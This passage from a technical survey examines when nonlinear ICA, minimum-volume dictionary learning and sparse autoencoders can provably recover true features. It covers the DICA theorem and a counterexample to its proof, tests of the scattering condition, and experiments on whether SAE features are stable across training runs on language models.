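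For example, suppose the data points are spread evenly over the triangle 0 < x₂ < x₁ < 1. For a given x₁, x₂ is spread evenly between 0 and x₁, so x₂/x₁ is independent of x₁. Similarly, for a given x₂, x₁ is spread evenly between x₂ and 1, so (x₁ − x₂)/(1 − x₂) is independent of x₂. Both pairs of independent features reproduce the data exactly, and each feature in the second pair depends on both features in the first.

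An analyst can also transform the data in any way before applying Darmois's construction, so almost any function of the data can pass for an independent feature. Assumptions about the shape of each feature's distribution don't rule this out, because the analyst can reshape the constructed features to match.

### Side information

According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), the main remedy is to observe an auxiliary variable, such as a time index or an experimental condition. The features must be independent of one another at each value of this variable, and their distributions must change enough from one value to another.

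Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for recordings divided into time segments. Within a segment, the log-density of a data point is a sum of one term per feature plus the logarithm of a Jacobian determinant. The determinant is the same in every segment because f doesn't change. Subtracting one segment's log-density from another's removes it and leaves a weighted sum of functions qᵢ(sᵢ), one per feature. Two models that fit every segment must agree on all these sums. If there are more segments than features and the weights vary enough, the functions in one model must be linear combinations of those in the other, and linear ICA can then separate them.

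This recovers qᵢ(sᵢ) rather than sᵢ. In the simplest models, where only the variances change between segments, qᵢ(sᵢ) is the square of sᵢ, so the sign of each feature is lost.

### Sparse Jacobians

Without side information, a theorem has to restrict f. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang) studies maps in which each observed variable depends on only some of the features. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) generalises that theorem and drops the assumption that the features are statistically independent. For single features, its main condition is that the sets of observed variables affected by any two features may overlap, but neither set may contain the other. Each feature must therefore affect some observed variable that the other does not. This is another form of the singleton intersection property from dictionary learning.

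The learned Jacobian must also have no more nonzero entries than the true one. That is still not enough, because blending two features can cancel some entries. For example, suppose a linear map has the columns (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1), so that neither feature affects all the variables that the other does. Replacing the first column with the difference between the two gives (0, 0, 1, −1). This reduces the total number of nonzero entries from six to five, so the sparsest Jacobian belongs to the wrong features. Matthes and colleagues add an assumption that rules out such cancellations and note that it usually holds when f is sufficiently nonlinear. They also note that if each feature shared less than half of its nonzero entries with the others, no blend could reduce the total.

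Even so, Zheng and Zhang warn that sparsity may not hold for every feature. A lamp's brightness, for instance, affects almost every pixel in a photograph, so for most other features, it affects every pixel they do.

### Perpendicular columns

Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) allows every feature to affect every observed variable but requires the columns of the Jacobian to be perpendicular at every point. Polar coordinates are an example, because increasing the radius moves a point outwards and increasing the angle moves it sideways.

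Stricter versions allow little nonlinearity. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that f must be linear, apart from a constant shift, if there are as many observed variables as features and the columns are perpendicular with length 1 everywhere. If the perpendicular columns can change length from point to point but are all the same length at any given point, f is called conformal. *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (2026) recounts a 2022 proof that nonlinear ICA is identifiable for conformal maps, but these form a very restricted class in three or more dimensions. For IMA itself, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* reports that perpendicular columns exclude Darmois's solutions but are not known to identify the features on their own.

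Assuming independence is often unrealistic. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) gives the example of images in which the illumination depends on the object's shape.

### Maximising the volume of the Jacobian

Nguyen and Fu instead apply the volume criterion to the Jacobian, in a method called diverse influence component analysis (DICA). Each row of the Jacobian is the gradient of one observed variable and lists its response to each of the d features. The linear proofs required the codes to be scattered in a polytope, while DICA requires this of the gradients, so the observed variables take the place of the samples.

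The sufficiently diverse influence condition has two parts, which must hold at every s:

1. All m gradients lie in a diamond whose corners are at distances w₁(s), …, w_d(s) along the coordinate axes, and their convex hull contains the largest ellipsoid in that diamond.
2. The boundary of the hull touches the ellipsoid only at the centres of the diamond's facets.

Every feature must therefore increase some observed variables and decrease others. The features may be statistically dependent, and no entry of the Jacobian has to be zero.

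DICA trains an encoder that maps data points to learned features and a decoder that maps them back. If J̃ is the decoder's Jacobian, the method solves

maximise the average of log det(J̃ᵀJ̃) subject to exact reconstruction and every row of J̃ having ℓ1 norm at most C.

The constant C only sets the scale of the learned features. Nguyen and Fu prove that if the condition holds at every s, any optimal solution recovers the features up to their order and an invertible function of each.

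For a linear map, J̃ is the dictionary, so DICA looks for a large dictionary whose rows are limited. Tatli and Erdogan look for large codes in a limited region, which corresponds to a small dictionary. DICA therefore assumes much less about the codes than they do, but much more about the dictionary.

The condition also depends on which axes describe the data. Rotating the observed space leaves det(J̃ᵀJ̃) unchanged but changes the rows of the Jacobian, so the condition can hold before the rotation and fail after it. Whether the Jacobian is sparse also depends on the axes. Pixels and genes provide natural axes, but the axes of a language model's activations can be arbitrary, as in the earlier example of multiplying the word embeddings by an invertible matrix.

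### The proof in three steps

Let h be the function that takes the true features to the learned ones. The chain rule gives

J(s) = J̃(h(s)) J_h(s),

where J_h is the Jacobian of h. Each learned gradient is therefore H times the true gradient, where H is the transpose of the inverse of J_h(s). This reduces the nonlinear problem to a matrix problem at each s, of the same form as replacing codes S by HS.

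The second step applies the polar-set proof for the diamond. Set C = 1, and rescale the axes at s so that the diamond's corners are at distance 1. With gradients in place of codes, the earlier bound on the determinant applies, and undoing the rescaling gives

|det H| ≤ 1 / (w₁(s) × … × w_d(s)).

The learned volume at s is |det H| times the true volume, so this inequality bounds the learned volume from above. Equality holds only if H matches each learned feature with one true feature.

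Suppose the optimal solution reaches the ceiling everywhere. The matching between learned and true features could still differ from one s to another. The third step rules this out by continuity, because J_h would have to become singular to change from one matching to another, and it is invertible everywhere.

The last step also needs an assumption about the region the features occupy. Suppose the region is shaped like a U in the plane, with s₂ as the height. A learned feature could depend only on s₂ near every point and still be a different function of s₂ in each arm. Matthes and colleagues exclude such regions in their theorem by requiring that the region remain connected when any one feature is held fixed. Convex regions always satisfy this.

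### When the weights depend on several features

The proof must also show that the optimal solution reaches the ceiling. Nguyen and Fu argue that if it did not, another solution would have a larger volume. They construct this other solution by rescaling each feature separately, so that the new version of feature i changes at the rate wᵢ(s) when sᵢ changes. But the derivative of a function of sᵢ alone can depend only on sᵢ. The other solution therefore exists only if each weight wᵢ(s) depends on no feature except sᵢ, whereas the condition lets the weights vary with all of s.

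A small example shows that this problem affects the theorem itself, not only its proof. Let two features, s₁ and s₂, be uniformly distributed over the square [−1, 1]², and let ε be a small positive number. The eight observed variables have gradients close to the eight points of the earlier diamond example with t = 0.75, multiplied by e^(εs₁s₂). Such functions exist because the absolute values of each variable's two partial derivatives only have to add up to e^(εs₁s₂). The diverse influence condition then holds everywhere with w₁ = w₂ = e^(εs₁s₂), which depends on both features.

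The ceiling on log |det H| is −2εs₁s₂, and its average over the square is 0. If the solution rescales each feature separately, H is diagonal, with entries of size α(s₁) and β(s₂). Averaging the limits on the rows gives α(s₁) + β(s₂) ≤ 2e^(−εs₁s₂), so

log α(s₁) + log β(s₂) ≤ −2εs₁s₂

for every pair of values. Setting s₁ and s₂ to the same value c and averaging over c shows that log |det H| is at most −2ε/3 on average.

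Now consider the blended features

ŝ₁ = k(s₁ + ε(3s₁²s₂ − s₂³)/6) and ŝ₂ = k(s₂ + ε(3s₁s₂² − s₁³)/6).

To first order in ε, they satisfy the limits on the rows when k = 1 + ε/4, and log |det H| then averages −ε/2. When ε is small enough, this average is higher than that of any solution that keeps the features separate. Maximising the volume therefore favours blended features even though the diverse influence condition holds everywhere.

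The argument does work if each wᵢ depends only on sᵢ, because one can then choose units for each feature that make the diamond the same at every s. Linear maps are an example, because their Jacobian is constant. Nguyen and Fu's later conference poster still lets the weights vary with all of s. As of the end of January 2026, they had posted no revision of the paper since October 2025.

### How many observed variables the condition needs

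Nguyen and Fu say it is evident that the condition requires m to be at least 2d. The earlier count of codes in a diamond proves this when applied to gradients. If each observed variable responds to at least q features, there must be at least d × 2^q observed variables, and setting q = 1 gives 2d.

With exactly 2d observed variables, every gradient must be at a corner of the diamond. Each observed variable then responds to a single feature, and each feature increases one variable and decreases another. The weights also depend on one feature each, so the problem with the comparison solution doesn't arise. But this Jacobian is as sparse as possible, with one nonzero entry per row.

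Denser Jacobians need more observed variables. Nguyen and Fu state that once m exceeds 2d, the condition covers infinitely many completely dense Jacobians. By the same count, a completely dense Jacobian needs at least 24 observed variables for three features and 160 for five.

The condition is also fragile because at least 2d gradients must lie exactly on the diamond's surface, and an analyst can adjust only the d weights to make them fit. Nguyen and Fu argue that a large m helps because randomly drawn gradients fill more and more of the diamond. But if the gradients come from a continuous distribution inside the diamond, the condition fails with probability 1 for every finite m and holds only in the limit. A method may still work when the condition holds approximately, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

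The requirement that m be at least 2d rules out superposition, since a layer with 4,096 dimensions could have at most 2,048 features.

### Requiring the condition at finitely many points

A second theorem by Nguyen and Fu requires the diverse influence condition at only N values of s. It assumes that the true and learned functions change at limited rates, and that small neighbourhoods around the N points overlap to form one connected region. The matching between learned and true features cannot change within a neighbourhood, so the overlaps make it the same throughout the region. The region must also contain enough probability that volume losses outside it cannot outweigh gains inside it. The theorem then bounds the average recovery error by a quantity that shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

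"Enough" depends on how strongly the log-volume changes with the network's parameters. The theorem assumes that for any two sets of parameters and every s, the difference in log-volume is at least a fixed positive multiple of the distance between the parameters. Ordinary neural networks violate this assumption, because swapping two different hidden neurons changes the parameters but not the network's function, so the log-volume stays the same. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the networks in the experiments. It also uses the same comparison solution as the first theorem, so it has the same problem with the weights.

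### Tests on simulated mixtures

Nguyen and Fu compared DICA with an autoencoder that penalises large Jacobian entries to encourage sparsity, one that encourages perpendicular columns, and one with no extra term. They generated three kinds of data:

- Mixture A is linear, with statistically dependent Gaussian features and a random matrix designed to satisfy the condition approximately.
- Mixture B applies the function a cos(z) + z to each output z of a mixture like A, with a between 0.5 and 1.
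- Mixture C uses random neural networks, modified so that a single feature dominates each of half the observed variables.

Each experiment used 30,000 samples. The score, R², measures how well a flexible regression predicts each true feature from its matched learned feature, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives averages over ten trials with five features and 60 observed variables.

| Mixture | DICA | Sparse Jacobian | Perpendicular columns | Plain autoencoder |
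|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

DICA had the highest average score for every mixture, but its lead was smaller with two features. On mixture A with two features and 30 observed variables, DICA averaged 0.92 (standard deviation 0.16) and the plain autoencoder averaged 0.88 (standard deviation 0.13).

The theorem only partly explains these results. In mixture B, the nonlinearity multiplies each gradient by its own factor, which ranges from 1 − a to 1 + a as the features vary. Nguyen and Fu say that the condition still holds approximately when a is small, but at a = 0.75 the factor ranges from 0.25 to 1.75. They also have less control over the condition in mixture C, which they used partly as a test of robustness. Like Tatli and Erdogan, they tuned the methods using known true features, in this case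 on separate data.

Another experiment kept three features in mixture C and reduced the number of observed variables.

| Observed variables, m | DICA | Sparse Jacobian | Perpendicular columns | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
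| 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The condition cannot hold with fewer than six observed variables, and in that range DICA did about as well as the plain autoencoder. DICA's score had already fallen from 0.90 to 0.71 by m = 10, where the condition could still hold in principle. At m = 5, the sparse method scored clearly higher than DICA, so volume is not always a better criterion than sparsity when there are few observed variables.

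### Simulated genes and handwritten digits

The most realistic test used SERGIO, a simulator of gene activity in single cells. The latent features were the concentrations of transcription factors, which are proteins that turn genes up or down. Nguyen and Fu took five transcription factors and 178 of the genes they regulate from a database of published experiments on mice, and simulated 20,000 cells. To make the task harder, they kept only 30% of the genes with a single regulator and added weak random links between transcription factors and genes.

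DICA recovered all five concentrations almost perfectly. Each learned feature had an R² close to 1 with one transcription factor and close to 0 with the others. The average correlation between learned and true features was close to 1, compared with 0.66 for the sparse method and 0.57 for the plain autoencoder. The researchers could not enforce the diverse influence condition here, but they consider it plausible because some links activate genes and others repress them. The data still came from a simulator, and the researchers chose the link strengths.

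They also trained DICA with ten latent features on 1,024-pixel images of handwritten digits. Gradually changing one learned feature turned a 3 into a 9, and changing another turned a 0 into a 6. Other features had no clear meaning, and some changes distorted the images until they no longer looked like handwriting. By the count above, the condition could not hold for these images if every pixel responded to seven or more of the ten features.

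Computing the determinant is an obstacle for larger models, because DICA needs it at every data point and the amount of computation grows with the cube of m. Nguyen and Fu also tried a substitute that needs less computation, the sum of squared distances between the Jacobian's columns, which grows with the square of m. With three features and 40 observed variables, the substitute reduced the time per training pass from 31 to 25 milliseconds and the R² from 0.94 to 0.91.

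## What do the proofs assume, and can it be checked?

The theorems discussed so far assume things about the true codes and the true dictionary, which an analyst never observes. The table compares the main ones.

| Theorem | Model | Condition on codes or influences | d and m | Noise | Samples | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Linear, codes are proportions | Hull contains every mixture up to a set purity | d ≤ m | None | No count | A and S |
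| Tatli and Erdogan | Linear, codes in a known polytope | Codes scattered in the polytope | d ≤ m | None | No count, but at least 2d for the diamond | A and S |
| Hu and Huang | Linear | Signed sums of codes scattered in the cube | d ≤ m | None | Order of d log d for random codes, with an error in the proof | A and S |
| Cohen and Gillis | Linear, at most q nonzero entries | Enough well-spread points on each hyperplane | d ≤ m | None | Order of d³/(d − q)² | A and S |
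| Garfinkle and Hillar | Linear, at most q nonzero entries | Each feature is the only one shared by its supports | Any, if the spark exceeds 2q | Small | Grows with C(d, q) | A, to within a multiple of the noise |
| Sun and Huang | Linear | In effect, one active feature per code | d > m | None | No reliable count | A, and S under a further assumption |
| Nguyen and Fu | Nonlinear | Gradients scattered in a diamond at every s, with each weight depending on one feature | 2d ≤ m | None | Unlimited | Each feature, up to order and an invertible function |

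No row combines more features than dimensions, several active features per code and a practical number of samples.

### Exact fits and noise

Almost every result in the table assumes that the model fits the data exactly. Nguyen and Fu also assume that their neural network can represent the true function perfectly.

The scattering condition alone guarantees nothing unless the fit is exact. Lin and colleagues showed that for any noise level above zero, there are data whose smallest simplex is far from the true one. Similarly, in the eight-point diamond example, lowering t from 0.71 to 0.70 moves each code by only 0.014, but the basis selected by volume rotates by 45 degrees.

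*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* proves a guarantee for noisy mixtures by requiring the codes to be more scattered. As in Lin and colleagues' theorem, the hull of the codes must contain every mixture up to a set purity. The paper writes this limit as 1/p, with p² between 1 and d − 1. If p² = 50, the hull must contain every mixture that is no purer than an even mixture of 50 atoms. When p² is near d − 1, this is the ordinary scattering condition. When p² = 1, the data must include a pure example of every atom.

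The analyst then looks for the smallest dictionary that reconstructs every data point to within a distance ε, where ε is also the largest error in the data. Let q² = d − p², let ‖A‖ be the largest singular value of the true dictionary, and let σ be its smallest, which is close to zero when the atoms are almost linearly dependent. The theorem requires

ε ≤ C₁ (min(q, √2) − 1)² × (σ/d^4.5) × (q²/p²).

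Every recovered atom then lies within

C₂ ‖A‖ √(ε d^3.5 p² / (σ q² min(q² − 1, 1)))

of the matching true atom. The paper does not specify the constants C₁ and C₂. As p² approaches d − 1, q approaches 1 and the permitted noise falls to zero. Because of the square root, halving the error bound takes a quarter of the noise.

The permitted noise also falls quickly with the number of atoms. With 100 atoms and p² = 50, it is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ times C₁σ. A second theorem covers data with nearly pure examples of every atom. Under it, the permitted noise falls only as 1/d^1.5, and the error bound is a term proportional to ε plus a term for how far the examples are from pure. These bounds may be too pessimistic, since nobody has shown that they are tight. But even with pure examples, no method can tolerate noise much above σ, because noise of that size can make the atoms linearly dependent.

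### The number of features

The volume theorems take d as given. An analyst can find d by computing the rank of X if the fit is exact, the atoms are linearly independent, and the codes span all d dimensions. Noise usually raises the rank to its maximum, so the analyst must then judge which directions are real. With an overcomplete dictionary, the rank cannot equal d even in perfect data, because d is greater than m and the rank is at most m.

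An exact fit is impossible with fewer than d atoms, and the volume criterion stops working with more than d. For example, suppose the data fill a triangle and an analyst fits four atoms in the triangle's plane. That plane and the origin span at most three dimensions, so the four atoms are linearly dependent and det(AᵀA) is zero. Every quadrilateral that encloses the triangle, however large, therefore ties for the smallest volume.

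The true volume of such shapes is difficult to measure, so some researchers minimise det(AᵀA + δI) instead, for a small positive δ. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* notes that nobody has proved that this recovers the atoms. In practice, the surplus atoms may divide a feature into variants. Vu Thanh fitted six atoms to the Samson image, which researchers usually model with three materials, and grouped the results into varieties of the same material. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that most true atoms are still recovered when there are surplus atoms, but their theorem needs enormous samples.

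### The polytope

A good fit is not evidence that the analyst has assumed the right polytope, because any finite set of codes fits inside a cube or a diamond if the analyst shrinks the codes and lengthens the atoms to compensate.

The scattering condition can't determine which polytope is correct either. Suppose the data points are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). An analyst who assumes the codes lie in a square can use the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), while one who assumes a diamond can use (1, 1) and (1, −1). In each case, the codes fall on the four corners of the assumed polytope. Both fits are exact, both sets of codes are sufficiently scattered, and each basis is the unique optimum for its polytope, even though the two bases differ by 45 degrees.

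### A global optimum

The volume theorems apply only to the global optimum. An analyst with two exact fits can reject the one with the worse volume, but cannot tell whether a third fit would be better than both.

Finding the smallest simplex around a set of points is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Polynomial-time algorithms do exist when the data include a pure example of every atom, or when there are at most four atoms. Whether extra scatter makes the problem easier is an open question. According to Abdolali and colleagues, methods that list every facet of the data's hull can handle only about ten atoms. In simulations, Hu and Huang could confirm that their algorithm reached the global optimum only because they knew the true dictionary.

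*Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) shows that, even for simple data, the true dictionary may not be the global minimum of the standard ℓ1 objective, so even a perfect optimiser might not find it. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the true dictionary is the only sharp local minimum, a point from which the objective rises at least in proportion to distance. It also proposes a test that an analyst can use to check whether a fitted dictionary is a sharp local minimum.

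### Sufficient but not necessary

Some of these assumptions cannot be dropped, such as the symmetry condition on the polytope and, for mixtures of three or more materials, the requirement that some codes exceed the purity threshold.

Full scattering is sufficient for the volume criterion to select the true basis, but not necessary. For the cube, full scattering requires the hull of the codes to contain the unit ball. The six codes (1, 0.25), (0.25, 1), (−1, 1) and their negatives fail this condition, because one side of their hull is only 0.88 from the origin. The rows of any permitted change of basis must lie in the polar of this hull, a hexagon with corners ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1) and ±(0.8, 0.8). The absolute determinant is largest when both rows are at corners, where it can be 1, 0.8 or 0. It equals 1 only for signed permutations, so the volume criterion still selects the true basis.

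Sun and Huang describe their condition for overcomplete dictionaries as almost minimal. But their algorithm recovered dictionaries when each code had five active features, a case the condition excludes.

Using a different criterion can also weaken the assumptions. The facet-counting method described by Abdolali and colleagues requires d data points on each facet of the true simplex, plus some minor conditions, which is typically a weaker requirement than scattering. For the ℓ1 method, Wu and Yu (2018) give a condition in *Local Identifiability of ℓ1-minimization Dictionary Learning* that they call sufficient and almost necessary, but it covers only dictionaries near the true one.

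### Why scattering is hard to test

Suppose someone did know the true codes. Checking whether they are scattered would still be NP-hard in general.

For nonnegative codes, the test looks for blends of features that could pass as features themselves. A blend has a list of weights x that add up to 1, and its value must not be negative on any data point. Each true feature is such a blend, with a single weight of 1, so its list of weights has length 1. The codes are scattered if no other permitted blend has a list of weights as long as that. The test must therefore solve

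maximise ‖x‖ subject to x₁ + … + x_d = 1 and x·s ≥ 0 for every code s.

The permitted weights form a polytope, and the longest vector in a polytope is at one of its corners. The number of corners can grow exponentially with d, and no known method always avoids searching through them. The tests for Hu and Huang's condition and for its later extensions have the same form.

A simpler test can rule out many cases. For each feature, an equal blend of all the other features must be a nonnegative combination of the codes. An analyst can check this in polynomial time with d linear programs, one for each feature. Since the blend excludes one feature, only codes without that feature can contribute to it, so each feature must be absent from at least d − 1 data points.

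*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) reports that random codes almost always pass the full test once each feature has d − 1 zeros, but this cannot be true when each feature has exactly d − 1. With three features, the two codes that lack feature 1 must lie on opposite sides of the even mixture of features 2 and 3 to pass. Random codes do this half the time, and the same must happen for the other two features, so the chance of passing is at most one in eight.

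### What exact solvers can certify

Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, solve the full problem with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. They prove that searching weights between −1 and 1 is enough. Gurobi divides this region into boxes and calculates an upper bound on ‖x‖ in each. It discards any box whose bound rules out a better solution and divides the others again. The search can stop as soon as it finds a permitted blend whose weights have length above 1.0001.

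They tested random sparse codes, using 20 data sets per setting and a five-minute limit per run. For up to ten features and ten times as many codes as features, the average time never exceeded 6.3 seconds. With 20 features and 200 codes, the average was 31 seconds when three features were active at once, but every run reached the time limit when 6 to 12 were active. Reaching the limit without finding a violation is encouraging but does not prove there is none.

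A data set can pass the simpler test but fail the full one. This happened for 7 of the 20 data sets with eight features, 40 codes and four active features per code.

Gillis and Luce also tested codes that a minimum-volume method had recovered from five hyperspectral images with three to seven materials. Each check took less than 15 seconds, even for an image with 160,000 pixels. The codes for Jasper Ridge, Urban and San Diego airport passed. The codes for Terrain passed the simpler test but failed the full one, and the codes for Samson failed both. Yet volume methods have found atoms close to the reference spectra for Samson, so a failed test does not mean the atoms are wrong.

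### Testing the recovered codes

The theorems are about the true codes, but nobody knows those, so Gillis and Luce had to use recovered codes. Testing the recovered codes still gives some information.

The theorem applies to any exact fit with scattered codes. If the recovered fit is exact and its codes pass the test for scattering, we can apply the theorem to it as if it were the true fit and conclude that it is the unique global optimum. This shows that the algorithm did not stop at a poor solution, which is otherwise hard to establish.

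Passing the test does not prove that the recovered features are the true ones. If the true codes were also scattered, the true and recovered fits would both be the unique optimum, so they would be the same. But the true codes may not be scattered. In the eight-point example with t = 0.6, the criterion selects the wrong basis, even though the fit is exact and globally optimal and its codes pass the test for uniqueness.

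If the recovered codes are not scattered in the assumed polytope and the fit is a global optimum, then the true codes are not scattered in it either. If they were, the theorem would guarantee that the recovered codes equal the true ones, so the recovered codes would be scattered too. If the fit might be only a local optimum, we can't conclude anything about the true codes from this failure.

Gillis and Luce explain that, with noisy data, a successful test shows only that the recovered factors are unique for their own product AS, which is a cleaned-up version of the data X. Another dictionary might fit X equally well. Ruling that out requires a theorem about noise, such as the one above, and that theorem also depends on the unknown true codes.

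### A language model's activations

Activations fail several of these requirements. An SAE leaves some reconstruction error by design, and the noise theorem cannot cover this error when the dictionary is overcomplete, as with the 131,072 atoms that Bricken and colleagues fitted to 512 neurons. The theorem takes σ to be the d-th singular value, which is zero for an overcomplete dictionary, so it permits no noise.

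The number of features is also unknown. The rank of the layer's activations is at most 512 whether the layer represents a thousand features or a million, so the rank can't be used to count them. Researchers choose the dictionary size before training, and no volume theorem establishes what happens if they choose the wrong size.

The scattering theorems allow features to be statistically dependent, but not so dependent that one is never active without another, as "leash" is never active without "dog" in the earlier example. The simpler test requires the codes without "dog" to produce an equal blend of all the other features, including "leash". None of those codes contains "leash", so the test fails however much text the researchers collect. If leashes occasionally appear without dogs, the test might succeed, but only with enough of these examples.

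Estimates of how many samples are enough assume that features occur independently. The d log d estimate, from Hu and Huang's random model and Sun and Huang's extension of it, therefore does not apply to features that tend to occur together.

Activations probably meet the requirement that each feature be inactive on at least d − 1 data points, because most features are inactive on most text. But the exact test exceeded its time limit with only 20 features. For Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary, the simpler test would require solving 131,072 linear programs, each with one unknown per data point.

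## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Researchers cannot easily check the theorems' assumptions for a language model, but they can train an SAE twice from different random initial weights and compare the learned features. If the activations and the training method determine the features, both runs should find the same ones.

### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. Only the random seed that set their initial weights differed.

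The researchers then paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the pairs' average cosine similarity. The cosine is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once for the atoms and once for the directions the encoder uses to detect features. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard. For SAEs with about 131,000 atoms on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

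Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The feature paired with it in a second run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words.

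Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Position*. They paired only the atoms and averaged the absolute cosines over all pairs. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest code entries, scored about 0.80 on Pythia-160M.

This figure is an average cosine, whereas the 42% is a share of features, so the two can't be compared directly. An average of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.8, in which case all of them would pass a threshold of 0.7, or that four-fifths of the pairs are identical and the rest perpendicular, in which case only 80% would pass. In one comparison that Song and colleagues describe in detail, 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% could have passed. The experimental setups also differed. Song and colleagues used half as many atoms, a different part of the network and 500 million tokens, and for each type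 of SAE they chose the settings that gave the highest agreement.

Agreement depended strongly on how common a feature was. The average cosine was 0.51 for features active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most common ones. Pairs with higher cosines also had more similar descriptions. When a language model rated this similarity out of 10, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the pairs with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7.

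Two SAE runs can disagree even when both closely recover the true features. In a simulation with 80 true features and 160 atoms, the learned dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with only 0.77. Several atoms could represent the same true feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

Song and colleagues use Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem to explain the consistency of TopK SAEs. The theorem requires data for every possible support, so it is relevant to their smallest simulation, which had 16 features, three active at once, and about 89 random data points for each of the 560 possible supports. TopK SAEs recovered that dictionary with an average cosine of 0.97. But a dictionary of 16,384 atoms with 64 active at once has more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible supports, too many to cover with data.

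They also argue that training encourages the spark condition by encouraging the encoder to return the code that produced each data point. However, the loss only rewards accurate reconstruction. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), an encoder that always uses the first two reconstructs every point with nonnegative coordinates perfectly, but it never returns a code that uses the third atom.

### Which features change

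In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how stable individual features are. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much data, 10 billion tokens, lowered the share of these unstable features only to about 8%, where it levelled off.

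The type of SAE made a large difference. JumpReLU, in the table below, sets a code entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
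| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type reconstructed the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty more stable than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. In their experiment, the ℓ1 SAEs had many features that were almost never active, which lowered their average stability. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to revive inactive features, which may explain part of the disagreement.

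Together, the unstable atoms occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones (about 59–65% of the space, compared with 80–81%), and the main directions they covered in one run also accounted well for those in another. Different runs therefore seem to produce different bases for the same subspace, which is the same ambiguity as in the matrix W, but confined to part of the space.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a simulation that this mechanism is enough to cause instability. They placed 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but learned features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the dictionary's spark is at most 3, far too low to guarantee unique codes with eight active features. The researchers note that other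 mechanisms may also make features unstable in real models.

Unstable features matter less for reconstruction. Removing a set of stable features did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable features because those features are rarely active. Measuring stability also revealed a problem that scores for automatic descriptions missed. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared across runs, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly.

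### What the training objective guarantees

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when the best possible SAE recovers the true features. They assume independent, nonnegative features. Their SAE uses the same directions in the encoder and decoder and is trained only to minimise reconstruction error. They prove that the true dictionary is optimal as the probability that a feature is zero approaches 1, provided no two of its atoms have a positive inner product.

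This is because almost every nonzero data point then contains only one feature. The encoder takes the inner product of the data point with each atom and sets negative results to zero, so only the correct feature remains.

When several features are active, the codes can be wrong even if the dictionary is right. For example, suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the true code is (0.5, 1, 0.8). The second and third features partly cancel, so the data point is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). No encoder could recover the true code from this data point, because both codes produce it.

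The condition on inner products is restrictive. In m dimensions, at most 2m nonzero vectors can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative, so the result covers at most 1,024 features in a layer of 512 neurons.

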